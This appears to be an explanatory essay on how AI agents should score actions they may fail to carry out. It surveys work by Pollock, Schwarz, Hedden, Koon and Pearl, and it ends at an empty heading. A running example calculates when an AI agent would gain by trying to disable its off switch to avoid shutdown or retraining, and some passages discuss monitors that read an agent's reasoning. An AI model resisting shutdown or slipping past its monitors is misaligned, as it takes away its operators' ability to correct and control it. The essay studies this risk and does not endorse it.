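# How AI Agents Should Evaluate Actions They May Be Unable to Carry Out

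## What makes an option unreliable

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, company, robot or computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. In most versions of the theory, the agent lists its options, considers what would follow if it took each one, and picks the one with the best prospects. This assumes that the agent will carry out the option it picks, which is often false. An option is unreliable when choosing it does not guarantee that the agent will carry it out. For example, a robot that sets off to the left may slip. A program that tries to rewrite its own code may lack the permissions or stop halfway, or a supervisor may cancel the command.

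Some actions that an AI agent might fail at would resist human control, such as disabling an off switch. Whether the agent tries one depends on how it scores actions it would probably fail to carry out, so the scoring method matters in practice as well as in theory.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described the obvious procedure for an artificial agent, which is to go through the available actions, calculate the expected utility of each, and take the best. They acknowledged that it may be hard to determine which actions are available, then turned to how to evaluate actions once the list is given. This division is sensible, but neither part covers unreliable options. Whether "disable the switch" belongs on the list depends on whether the agent can do it, which the agent may not know.

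### Expected utility

An outcome is a way things may turn out, and its utility is a number representing how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given that option.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the outcomes would rank the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected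 utility, 4.4 to 4.

Rain and dry weather are "states", things outside the walker's control that affect how the choice turns out. The encyclopedia entry follows a common convention that no state rules out any act. Rain, for example, doesn't stop the walker from taking an umbrella. Unreliable options break this convention. If the umbrella may be in a locked cupboard, then "the cupboard is locked" is a state in which the walker cannot take it, and the table of acts and states has no outcome to put in the cell for that act and state.

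*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) usefully distinguishes acts from options. An act is what the agent does in the world, and an option is one of the alternatives whose values the agent compares when deciding. Even when nothing goes wrong, a correct description of the act may be unsuitable as an option. Someone who eats a berry from a bush may in fact be eating a blueberry, but if she thinks it might be a poisonous tutsan berry, "eat a blueberry" should not be among the options she compares. Evaluating that option means supposing that the berry is a blueberry, which leaves out the risk of poison. Evaluating "eat a berry from this bush" takes that risk into account.

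Attempts and commands also come between the choice and the finished act. An agent attempts an act when it starts to carry it out, whether or not it succeeds. A command is the output that a software agent or robot issues, such as a motor signal or a tool call (a request that another program do something), regardless of its effect. In Schwarz's example, a motor signal normally moves a robot to the left, but the robot gives probability 0.2 to interference from something like a slippery floor or a glass wall. If the robot picks that signal, the signal goes out, but the probability that the robot moves left is only 0.8.

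### Two ways of supposing

The phrase "its probability given that option" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. He needs the probability of passing *if* he studies, and that "if" can be read in two ways.

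*Conditional evaluation* scores an option by the agent's beliefs given that it takes the option, so that the option counts as evidence:

V(A) = Σ U(O) · P(O | A)

*Counterfactual evaluation* scores an option by what would happen if the agent took it, holding fixed everything that the option does not influence:

V(A) = Σ U(O) · P(O if the agent did A)

Both lines sum over the possible outcomes O, where U(O) is the utility of an outcome and P is the agent's probability. Philosophers call the first approach evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory. Brian Hedden has proposed renaming the second "counterfactual decision theory" because its guiding idea is to favour options that would have good outcomes if they came about. J. Dimitri Gallow thinks the change is unnecessary.

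The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with the supposition that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what we already believe, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using them, since we know he didn't. If we instead ask what would have happened if Germany had built them, we conclude that he probably would have used them.

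The same chapter has an everyday case in which the two evaluations lead to opposite choices. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking adds 1 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 10. Because smoking is a sign of the gene, her chance of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Conditional evaluation gives −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 for smoking and −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2 for abstaining, so she should abstain. Counterfactual evaluation holds the gene fixed, so her chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, and smoking comes out better by 1.

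Defenders of conditional evaluation reply that if the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, a person who feels the desire already has evidence that she carries the gene. Smoking then tells her nothing more, so the two conditional probabilities are equal and the methods agree. Philosophers dispute how widely this reply applies and which method is right. The best-known test case is Newcomb's Problem, in which a chooser can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing a thousand pounds. A reliable predictor has already put a million pounds in the closed box if she expects the chooser to take it alone, and has left it empty if she expects the chooser to take both. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it contains the million, but taking both adds a thousand pounds whatever the closed box contains. Philosophers have argued about the problem for over fifty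 years without agreeing.

One precise way to evaluate counterfactuals is to use a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the model. To find its effects, we remove the arrows that lead into X and work out what changes downstream. In the smoking case, do(smoke) removes the arrow from the gene to smoking, so the probability of having the gene does not change.

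Both formulas leave open whether A is the finished act, the attempt or the command. A theorist still has to choose among these after settling on conditional or counterfactual evaluation. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) argues against the assumption that agents can do whatever they choose, and he calls his problem orthogonal to the ones that gave rise to causal decision theory.

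### Four ways to fail

Sometimes the agent cannot even make an attempt. Pollock imagines burning a wooden block in an incinerator in front of you and then asking you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. For a software agent, the equivalent might be an account that its operators close before the time to act. An act's *availability*, p, is the chance that the agent will be able to attempt it. Availability matters even for acts that look easy now, because some time always passes between deciding and acting, and the opportunity can vanish in that time.

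The agent may also attempt the act and fail. For example, you might try to wiggle a finger before a muscle-paralysing injection has worn off. Schwarz's robot on the slippery floor can fail in the same way. The chance that the agent performs the act, given that it attempts it, is the *success probability*, q. Pollock counts an act as infallibly performable only if p and q are both 1, and he doubts that any act meets this standard. An agent that will attempt the act if it can has probability p × q of performing it. The product alone is not enough to evaluate the act, because a failed attempt can leave the agent much worse off, while planning on an act it never gets the chance to try may do it no harm.

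A stranger failure occurs when something else happens in place of what the agent selected. Schwarz describes a demon that watches your brain and, when it sees you forming a decision to turn right, causes you to decide to turn left, and vice versa. (In a milder version, the demon strikes you down before you can decide to turn left, which makes that decision unavailable.) Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. That restriction may be reasonable in a theory of human choice, but it is a serious limitation for AI agents, whose supervisors may replace their actions on purpose, for instance with a monitor that swaps a risky tool call for a harmless one. An *override* is any replacement of the agent's selected action by another, whether by a supervisor, a constraint or a fault. Overrides need separate treatment because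 the substitute action has its own effects, which the agent has to consider when it evaluates an option. A learning agent also has to avoid crediting its own choice with the substitute's results.

Finally, an agent may begin an act and later fail to follow through, even if nothing outside it stands in the way. In Pollock's example, someone decides to go to the grocery store this afternoon but gets distracted again and again until the afternoon is over, without ever changing their mind. Any act with several steps can fail this way. The AI textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* points out that what an agent should do now depends on what it will do later. For example, a painful medical test is worth having because of the treatment it makes possible, so there is no reason to do it if nobody will act on the result.

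An agent's later behaviour depends on its *policy*, the rule that determines which action it selects in each situation. *Self-modification*, in which an agent changes its own policy, goals or code, makes it especially hard to predict whether the agent will follow through. If an agent rewrites itself in stages, the earlier stages change the policy that it will use to carry out the later ones.

### An off switch, with numbers

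Suppose an AI agent has a task that is worth 10 to it if finished and 0 if its operators shut it down first. If it just works on the task, it has a 0.4 chance of being shut down before it finishes, so working is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The agent could also go for its off switch. A disabled switch guarantees that it finishes the task, and disabling it costs 1, so the act is worth 10 − 1 = 9. A failed attempt costs 1 too, and it alerts the operators, who shut the agent down; that is worth −1. Assume that the agent is certain it can at least try (p = 1), and that trying tells it nothing new about its chance of success. Then the attempt is worth

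9q + (−1)(1 − q) = 10q − 1

| Success probability q | Value of the attempt | Value of working on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 |

The attempt beats working only if q exceeds 0.7. Its value reaches 9, the value of the act, only when success is certain.

The threshold depends on s, the chance of shutdown while the agent works, and c, the amount an attempt subtracts from the payoff. The attempt is better when 10q − c is greater than 10(1 − s), that is, when q is greater than 1 − s + c/10. If c were 0, the threshold would be 0.6, the chance of finishing by ordinary work. If s rose from 0.4 to 0.7 with c still at 1, the threshold would fall to 0.4, because an agent that expects to be shut down anyway gives up less by making the attempt. If s were 0.1 with c still at 1, the threshold would be 1, and no attempt would be worth making.

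With the original numbers and q fixed at 0.2, the act is worth 9, the attempt is worth 1, and continuing to work is worth 6. An agent that compares 9 with 6 reaches for the switch, and four times out of five its operators shut it down with the task unfinished, while an agent that compares 1 with 6 keeps working. Which value should the agent use, that of the act or that of the attempt?

Suppose the agent goes by the value of the attempt and so leaves the switch alone. Then somebody installs a weaker lock, or the agent gets better at picking locks, and q rises to 0.8. The attempt is now worth 7, so the agent goes for the switch, though its goals and method of deciding haven't changed. If an agent leaves its controls alone only because q is low, what does that mean for the people who build it and the people who rely on the switch?

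## Why supposing that the act succeeds gives wrong values

The agent that compares 9 with 6 and reaches for the off switch assumes that it can infallibly perform any act it chooses. Pollock calls this assumption *action omnipotence*, and he argues that the usual rule of picking the act with the highest expected value is reasonable only if it holds. Suppose you would enjoy a film more than a book at home, so going to the cinema has the higher expected value. You can only get there by bus, and you think there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. The possible strike should affect your choice, but the expected value of going to the cinema is an average over the outcomes that follow if you go, so the chance that you never get there doesn't affect it.

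The rule may work for simple movements, but going to the cinema takes many steps, and Pollock argues that a theory of choice has to cover such acts too. He places acts on a continuum that runs from wiggling a finger through making coffee to saving the world. The founders of decision theory took their own examples from the middle of it. Leonard Savage wrote about breaking an egg into an omelette, and Richard Jeffrey about taking red wine to a dinner party.

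Simple movements can fail too. Suppose someone offers you $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes or $100 for wiggling your right one, and you have to choose now. Your right finger is paralysed, and you don't know whether the paralysis will wear off in time. If you suppose that you wiggle the right finger, you get $100, so the rule favours that choice even if the chance of recovery is only 1%. But with a 1% chance, it earns $1 on average, while choosing the left finger earns $10. Choosing the right finger is better only if the chance of recovery is above 10%.

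Removing acts that the agent is unable to perform from the list of options is not enough, as an example from Brian Hedden, quoted in the blog post *What are our options? (again)*, shows. Jane is hiking and comes to a raging creek. She could ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. She is in fact able to ford it, and fording has the highest expected utility of the three. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she would get across. Hedden concludes that she ought not to ford the creek. Fording stays on the list because Jane can do it, and supposing "I ford the creek" removes the doubt that counts against it.

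### Where the good news gets in

Schwarz argues that conditional and counterfactual evaluation both give the wrong values here. In his berry example, suppose you are 70% sure that the berry is a poisonous tutsan. Poisoning has utility −10, eating a blueberry has utility 1, and leaving the bush alone has utility 0. Eating the berry is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−10) = −6.7, so you should leave it alone. But if you score "I eat a blueberry" instead, you get 1, which wrongly favours eating the berry.

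Conditional evaluation uses the probability of poisoning given that you eat a blueberry. To find it, you discard every possibility in which you don't eat a blueberry and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. This discards every possibility in which you swallow a tutsan berry, so poisoning gets a probability of 0 and the option gets a value of 1.

Counterfactual evaluation keeps the tutsan possibilities and works out what would happen in each if you ate a blueberry. This means moving to the most similar possibility in which you do. Because you eat a blueberry there, poisoning again gets probability 0, or very close to it, and the option is worth 1.

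Counterfactual evaluation can't hold fixed that the berry is a tutsan while supposing that you eat it and it is a blueberry. This may be surprising, since it is meant to hold fixed whatever the option doesn't influence, and your choice doesn't influence what grows on the bush. In the smoking case, an intervention could break the link between smoking and the gene because that link was a correlation. But eating a blueberry logically requires the berry to be a blueberry, and no intervention can change that.

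Supposing that the act succeeds can also make a pointless act look worthwhile. Schwarz is almost sure that he can raise his arms, but there is a small chance, say 0.001, that his muscles have just stopped working. Suppose paralysis has utility −1,000. "I raise my arms" entails that he isn't paralysed, so under both counterfactual and conditional evaluation, paralysis gets probability 0 and the option has value 0. "I keep my arms down" is compatible with paralysis. Its value is −1 under counterfactual evaluation, and −1 or lower under conditional evaluation, because arms that stay down are some evidence of paralysis. Both methods therefore seem to give him a reason to raise his arms, and the reason looks stronger the more he dreads paralysis, even though raising his arms does nothing to prevent it.

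Now take "I disable the switch", with the earlier values of 9 if the agent disables the switch, −1 if it tries and fails, and 6 if the agent keeps working. Suppose an attempt fails exactly when the switch has a lock, which has probability 0.8, so the success probability q is 0.2.

- Conditional evaluation discards the possibilities with a working lock, because the agent doesn't disable the switch in any of them. All the probability goes to the outcome worth 9.
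- Counterfactual evaluation moves from each of those possibilities to the nearest one in which the agent does disable the switch. The lock may be missing there or may somehow give way, but the outcome is worth 9 in either case.

Both methods give 9, and they would give 9 if q were 0.001. The attempt is really worth 10q − 1, or 1 in this case, so the error is 8. In general the error is

(1 − q) × (value of success − value of failure)

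Supposing that the act succeeds causes little error in its value if the act rarely fails, or if failing is not much worse than succeeding. The error is largest when failure is both likely and much worse than success.

The two methods can still differ in how they treat the reason for the lock. Suppose the operators lock the switch when they plan to retrain the agent, and the agent would rather not be retrained. Conditional evaluation treats the disabled switch as evidence that there was no lock, and so no plan to retrain, and it counts the absence of a plan toward the value of the act. Counterfactual evaluation changes only what is needed for the switch to be disabled, so it leaves the plan in place. Conditional evaluation therefore makes a further mistake, besides the one both methods make.

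### The reply that the option is misdescribed

Schwarz concludes that "I raise my arms" was never one of his options, not that we need a new formula. The formulas are right about how good things are supposing that his arms go up, but he shouldn't base his decision on that supposition. *What are our options? (again)* describes a case similar to the off switch case. Bob suspects that a button works as a light switch, and it does. He can therefore turn on the light by pressing the button, but the option he should evaluate is "I press the button", which leaves open what the button does.

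Giving a general rule for describing options is harder. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that an agent's options are the most detailed propositions it can make true at will, so long as they form a partition, which is a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. This correctly excludes "Bob turns on the light by pressing the button". If that were an option, some other option would have to cover the possibility that the button is not a light switch, and Bob can't make that true. But the definition also leaves Bob with no options at all. When he makes something true, he generally also makes true its combination with any fact outside his control. The most detailed propositions he can make true therefore all include the fact that the button is a light switch. None of them covers the possibility that it isn't, so they don't form a partition.

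A vaguer description of the act can also give the wrong value. Schwarz imagines that you are rewarded if you close your eyes unintentionally and punished if you close them on purpose. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you sensibly decide to keep them open. If they close anyway, it will most likely be by accident, so "I close my eyes" scores well on both methods. Unlike "I eat a blueberry", which includes too much about the world, this description includes too little about how the act comes about.

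Under a more promising test, something is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it just by deciding. Suppose you know that one of your two berries is a blueberry and the other a tutsan, but not which is which. You can be certain that you are able to eat the blueberry, because one of the decisions open to you would lead to it. But you can't become certain that you *will* eat it just by deciding to, so eating the blueberry fails the test.

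Applied strictly, the test also rules out "I raise my arms", "I disable the switch" and almost every other act described in ordinary words. Many philosophers therefore treat attempts or decisions as the real options. But supposing that you make an attempt or a decision can also bring in good news. If you suspect that Schwarz's demon will strike you down before you can decide to turn left, supposing "I decide to turn left" rules out that danger, because you can make the decision only if he doesn't strike first.

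Schwarz thinks that ordinary descriptions usually do little harm. "I eat a berry from this bush" rules out sudden paralysis, but taking paralysis into account wouldn't change what you should do. The error formula also gives a small error here, since 1 − q is tiny. For the off switch, the error would be only 0.1 if q were 0.99.

The reply is right about the formulas, but it implies that an agent can't use them to decide what to do until something else has supplied suitable options. Some decision theorists similarly told Pollock in conversation that decision theory is abstract mathematics, and that a separate theory has to determine what to apply it to. He doesn't object, but he notes that the mathematics alone is then not a theory of rational choice. For an AI agent, whoever or whatever draws up its list of actions has to do the job of the separate theory. Developers often name a software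 tool after its intended result, such as "delete file". If the agent scores "delete file" by supposing that the file is gone, it is assuming omnipotence, whichever formula it uses.

### Interventions that nobody can make

Treating an action as an intervention, which sets a variable from outside the causal model, does not avoid the problem. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl discusses options named for their immediate results, such as "make him laugh" and "paint the wall red". He scores each one by supposing that the agent has performed the action and that its result is "firmly established", which excludes the possibility of failure from the calculation.

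His formula shows how this happens. Let X be the variable that the action sets, Z everything the action doesn't affect, and Y everything it may affect. Then

P(x, y, z | do(X = x\*)) = P(x, y, z) / P(x\* | z) if x = x\*, and 0 otherwise

The 0 removes every possibility in which the wall isn't red. Dividing by P(x\* | z), the probability of a red wall given what came before, scales up the probabilities of the possibilities that remain. After the intervention, the probability of a red wall is always 1, however unlikely it was before.

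Pearl proves that this calculation matches a version of the "most similar possibility" method used above. In that version, possibilities with the same past are equally similar, and they receive probability in proportion to the probability they already had. Intervening on the finished act is therefore a form of counterfactual evaluation, and it is wrong about unreliable acts in the same way.

In a causal model of the off switch, do(switch = disabled) removes the arrow from the lock to the switch. The lock still works, but the switch is disabled anyway. Lewis called this sort of change a little miracle. Pearl uses such changes to interpret sentences about things that nobody can manipulate. For "She would have been hired had she not been a woman", he removes a fictitious equation that fixes her gender, though he finds it hard to imagine a physical action that would do this. The method may be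 a good way to understand what the sentence means, but an agent deciding what to do needs to know what its own actions would lead to, and it can't make changes of this sort.

Another difficulty is that an agent can usually perform a high-level act in several ways. You can turn on a light by flicking a switch or, as Pollock suggests, by training a dog to rub against it. An agent might disable its off switch by cutting a wire, editing a file or persuading a technician, each with different side effects. The intervention do(switch = disabled) leaves out these side effects because it changes the switch directly.

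We could try to put the alternatives into the intervention, as in "cut the wire or edit the file". But Pearl warns that a causal model gives no single value to an action with an "or" in it, such as "paint the wall green or purple", until we specify how the agent picks between the alternatives. In his example, diners who had a terrible meal at restaurant 1 wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants. Drivers who choose freely take 80% of customers to restaurant 1, 10% to restaurant 2 and 10% to restaurant 3. These percentages don't determine where the diners would have gone instead. Suppose one driver in ten always goes to restaurant 3, while the others go to restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and to restaurant 2 otherwise. This gives the same percentages, but if the diners rule out restaurant 1 and each driver follows her own preferences, the chance of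 ending up at restaurant 2 is 90%, not the 50% that the equal shares suggest.

Pearl writes about alternatives rather than failures, but an unreliable act can be treated in much the same way. The agent can set a command, which leads to "disabled" or "not disabled" with probabilities that depend on the lock. Intervening on the command keeps the arrow from the lock to the switch, so the calculation still includes the possibility of failure.

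### A computer best left alone

So far, conditional and counterfactual evaluation have both failed on unreliable acts. Vassend (2022) claims in *Sometimes it is Better to do Nothing* that only evidential decision theory gets a certain everyday case wrong, one unrelated to Newcomb's Problem. The case involves a repair that may go badly, so it might seem to favor counterfactual evaluation for unreliable acts.

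You have a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and you have no technical expertise. You should leave the computer alone, for two reasons: leaving it alone won't change its chance of working, and tinkering with it will make that chance lower. Vassend argues that evidential decision theory can't accept both reasons. Suppose you think the computer has a 0.9 chance of working. Suppose also that its chance is 0.9 given that you leave it alone and 0.5 given that you tinker, and let w be the probability that you tinker. The overall chance that it works is then

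0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.9 − 0.4w

This should equal 0.9, but it is lower than 0.9 whenever w is above 0.

Causal decision theory avoids the conflict. For example, suppose a device works whenever part X is in the same state as part U. U is equally likely to be in either of two states, and X matches it nine times out of ten. Leaving the device alone doesn't alter the causal model, so its chance of working is still 0.9. Forcing X into a particular state breaks its connection to U, so the parts match only half the time and the chance falls to 0.5.

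The argument is less damaging to evidential decision theory than it first appears. An agent that uses conditional evaluation compares 0.9 with 0.5 and correctly leaves the computer alone. Vassend answers that a theory should also capture the reasons for a choice, especially when the agent has no precise probabilities to compare. His proof also has a gap. It requires only that the agent's beliefs fit some possible assignment of probabilities to its own acts, not that the agent assign them. An assignment with w = 0 fits and produces no contradiction, so the proof needs the extra premise that there is some chance of tinkering.

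Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that counterfactual evaluation can handle unreliable acts. In Vassend's model, an agent that interferes always succeeds in setting X, and only the device's behaviour afterwards can go wrong. In the computer story, he describes the options as leaving the computer alone and *trying* to repair it, so the chance of failure is already part of the option. If we replace "I try to repair the computer" with "I repair the computer", both methods give a probability of 1 that the computer works, against 0.9 for leaving it alone. Under either method, someone with no technical expertise should then start on the repair.

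## Scoring attempts, decisions or commands instead of acts

The usual remedy is to compare attempts instead of acts. When the buses may be on strike, you compare "try to go to the cinema" with "stay home and read", and a wasted walk to the bus stop becomes one of the outcomes that trying can have. According to Pollock, practical decision analysts do this routinely: they take the uncertainty out of the action and put it into the consequences. Suppose the film is worth 10, the book 6 and the wasted walk 0. With a 50% chance of a strike, trying is worth 5, so you should stay home, although supposing that you get to the cinema gives 10. In general,

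V(attempt) = q × (value of success) + (1 − q) × (value of failure)

For the off switch, this gives 10q − 1.

Scoring attempts, decisions or commands instead of acts works only if the agent can't fail at them. Otherwise the same error recurs, and Pollock doubts that any act is infallible. An undersea robot normally moves its arm directly, but if the arm malfunctions, the robot may have to push it with the other arm, which can also fail. People also mostly choose between ordinary acts, so a theory that scores only attempts still has to explain how those scores determine which act to choose.

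### Hedden's case for decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent's options are its decisions. He is interested in what an agent ought to do in light of its own beliefs. If you give a friend with a headache some pills that you have good reason to think are painkillers, you do what you ought to do in this sense, even if the pills turn out to be rat poison. This "ought" has to guide the agent, provide a basis for praise and criticism, and let others predict what a rational agent will do. Hedden derives three requirements from these jobs:

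- **Ability:** if something is an option for an agent, the agent is able to do it.
- **Belief:** the agent also believes that it is able to do it.
- **Dependence on mental states:** any agent with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

Ordinary acts can't meet all three. Suppose Jane and a twin with the same beliefs and desires stand at two raging creeks. Jane can cross hers and the twin can't. If an agent's options are the things it can do, crossing is an option for Jane but not for her twin, though neither can tell which of the two she is. If its options are the things it believes it can do, and both women believe they can cross, the twin has an option she can't carry out. If its options are the things it knows it can do, the two women's options differ again, because only Jane's belief is true.

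Hedden argues that decisions do better because which decisions you can make seems to depend only on your own mind. He adopts the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that you can decide to do something unless you believe the decision would be ineffective. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum for deciding now to drink a toxin later that will make you ill for a while. The payment depends only on the decision, so you could take the money and then not drink. But you expect to refuse when the time comes, so you can't make the decision. On Bratman's view, Jane and her twin can make the same decisions because they have the same beliefs. Hedden therefore defines an agent's options at a given moment as the full set of mutually exclusive decisions it can make then.

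Under this definition, an agent that is sure it would fail to disable its off switch can't decide to disable it. It may still be able to decide to *try*, and the value of that decision depends partly on how bad failure would be.

### Side effects of deciding

A decision can have effects that the act itself doesn't have. Hedden counts it as an advantage of his view that these effects influence the choice of an act, though this may seem wrong. Suppose you would prefer to stay home from church tomorrow, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to skip church and spares people who forget or sleep through the alarm. If you think you would most likely stay home by oversleeping, "I stay home" scores well, but "I decide to stay home" scores badly because it brings the punishment. Hedden thinks it is a mistake to recommend an act that looks good only if you don't choose it.

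The church case supports him, but the toxin puzzle counts against him. Deciding to drink the toxin earns you a reward, while drinking it only makes you ill, so the value of deciding to drink is a poor guide to whether you should drink. In a milder case from Schwarz, a choice is making you anxious, and it may be reasonable to decide just so that you can stop worrying.

A software agent's decision can likewise have consequences even if no command follows. Suppose a monitor reads the agent's reasoning and alerts the operators as soon as a plan to disable the switch appears. Deciding to disable the switch then triggers the alert even if the agent never issues the command, and scoring only the command would leave out that drawback. If nothing reacts to the agent's reasoning, the decision and the command get the same score, and the command is easier to identify.

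### A hidden intervener

Hedden's requirements face a problem from the demon who strikes you down if he sees you are about to make a certain decision. You can't make that decision, but your beliefs and desires are just what they would be if he weren't there. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to an agent in this position. In his view, there is nothing the agent ought to do, though it ought to be about to make the best decision.

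Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, shows that Hedden's view excuses too much. In Koon's example, you have some savings and can invest them wisely, buy a dozen lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will redirect your thoughts if you are about to choose the woodchipper. You buy the lottery tickets, and the angel does nothing. On Hedden's view, nobody can criticise you for wasting the money because of the angel's presence, but you plainly should have invested it.

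Hedden later narrowed the exemption to cases in which the intervener blocks the option that looks best to the agent. Koon replies with an imp who blocks only the investment. You would still be badly irrational if you passed up the lottery tickets and jumped into the woodchipper. An intervener removes the options it would block, but you are still responsible for choosing among the rest. Which options remain depends on the intervener as well as on your mind.

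Koon also argues that the ability requirement and the mental-state requirement together leave everyone without options:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be another agent in exactly the same mental state who is about to be struck dead by lightning.
2. Nobody can carry out anything in no time at all, not even a decision, so the doomed agent can't carry out anything.
3. By the ability requirement, the doomed agent has no options.
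4. By the mental-state requirement, the first agent has no options either.

Koon keeps the ability requirement, since without it we could blame people for failing to cure cancer. He drops the mental-state requirement, which removes Hedden's reason for restricting options to decisions. In Koon's account, an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements that an agent consciously controls, including mental ones. Setting off for Damascus left foot first is a different option from setting off right foot first. This makes the number of options enormous, which Koon accepts because a detailed list of decisions would be just as long.

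He notes that Hedden has since dropped the belief requirement as well. Dropping it creates a problem for anyone who still counts ordinary acts as options. A person who is able to walk a tightrope across a canyon, but isn't sure she can, could then face criticism for not walking it, because supposing that she walks it leaves out the possibility that she falls.

Koon's argument defeats Hedden's combination of requirements, but it only slightly weakens the case for scoring attempts. An agent doesn't need perfect knowledge of its options to include the risk of failure in their values. For software, cases like that of Jane and her twin can arise in practice. Two copies of a program may run with the same code, memory and inputs, one on an account that can edit the switch's settings and the other on an account that can't. The copies can perform different acts, but both can issue the command to edit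 the settings. Commands therefore come closer than acts to meeting Hedden's requirements, though not completely, because a copy that its operators are about to terminate can't issue any. The agent has to account separately for the risk that a command is unavailable.

### Whether an agent can fail to try

An agent may not always be able even to attempt an act. Pollock thinks, for example, that nobody could even try to paint a block once it had burnt to ash.

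Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue the opposite in *Trying without fail*, that a person who tries to try to do something always succeeds in trying to do it. If somebody asked whether you tried to lift a rock with your mind, it would be very odd to answer, "No, but I tried to try." It is unclear how you could have tried to try and failed, or how scrunching up your face differently could have made you succeed.

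Holguín and Lederman's view requires that people can try to do things they believe to be impossible, which many philosophers deny. They imagine someone pushing a brick wall as hard as possible to prove to a wall company's shareholders that it won't fall over. If that person were only pretending to try, the demonstration would be a fraud. A teacher can also try to trisect a 60-degree angle with straightedge and compass to show the class that it doesn't work. Holguín and Lederman suggest that when we seem unable even to try something, we usually just haven't thought of a way to try. One could therefore reply to Pollock that dabbing paint at the ashes would be a way of trying.

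The reply is strained, but it fits their very permissive sense of "try". In that sense, someone who bought plane tickets to Nepal and then had to cancel because of a pandemic has tried to climb Everest. Pollock uses a more demanding sense, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

Attempts in the permissive sense are hard to fail at but also hard to score. An agent might try to disable its off switch by picking the lock, by sending a request to the control server, or by looking up the manual and getting no further. These attempts differ in their chances of success and in what happens if they fail. "I try to disable the switch" has no definite value until the agent settles which attempt it would make. Holguín and Lederman claim only that tryings pass one restrictive test for being options, and they don't say how finely to divide tryings. A command such as "send this request to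 this server" is specific enough for an agent to estimate its chance of success.

### Options that the agent can't describe

Schwarz borrows Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman aiming at a distant target. The marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, in effect choosing among thousands of ways to set his joints. The description "He decides to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish between these settings, and the marksman doesn't know the precise description that would. If you offered him a prize for deciding on one exact set of joint angles, it wouldn't be irrational for him to miss out on it, because he has no idea which decision would win.

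Schwarz argues that the marksman voluntarily controls the direction in which he points the rifle, rather than merely choosing to aim while some unconscious process does the rest. The marksman's goals and information explain why he points it in that direction. A theory of his choice therefore needs an option for each direction, even though he could describe hardly any of them.

Jeffrey's own solution was to stop treating an option as a statement that the agent makes true. On his view, choosing an option means giving new probabilities to several statements at once. When you decide to eat the berry, you might eat a blueberry or a poisonous berry, or lightning might strike you first. Your option is the assignment of probabilities to all these possibilities. Schwarz's robot would have the option "move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2". This option includes the risk of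 failure, so evaluating it can't leave that risk out.

But the robot needs some way to find these probabilities, and they change with its information. If it learns that the floor may be slippery, its option may become "move left with probability 0.5". A designer could program in a formula:

P(moves left) = P(no wall, dry floor) + 0.5 × P(no wall, slippery floor)

If the robot assigns probability 0.7 to a clear path with a dry floor, 0.2 to a clear path with a slippery one, and 0.1 to a wall, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Schwarz objects that a fixed formula is too rigid, because the robot should be able to learn from experience when a command works and revise its view.

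He therefore proposes "virtual" options. For each command X that the robot can issue, the designer adds a new symbol, X\*, to the robot's belief system. When the robot chooses X\*, its hardware issues X. The symbol doesn't describe anything, such as "I move left" or "current flows down this wire", but the robot can learn what tends to happen when it chooses X\*. It may come to assign probability 0.8 to moving left given X\*, and 0.5 given X\* and a slippery floor. Jeffrey's probabilities then follow from what the robot has learned.

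Virtual options solve the marksman's problem, since he can have thousands of them without being able to describe any. They also don't carry the good news that "I raise my arms" did. Choosing makes the agent certain only of X\*, so it can still doubt whether its arm will move or even whether the signal went out. The drawback is that the theory's options mean nothing to anyone else, though in everyday cases an ordinary description can usually replace them.

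Another approach goes back to Leonard Savage, who represented an act by the outcome it would have in each possible state of the world. Sending the command to disable the switch, for example, leads to success if there is no lock and to failure if there is. The option consists of "if" statements about what would happen, so it already includes failure. Schwarz objects that somebody still has to work out which outcomes belong to which concrete act. He suggests that virtual options can help, because an agent can learn what each of its commands would lead to in each state.

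Software agents already come close to Schwarz's design, and they have one advantage over the marksman because they can write out their commands exactly. A meaningless label for a command also has an advantage over a name like "delete file", because the agent must then consult its experience of what the command does.

### Commands as interventions

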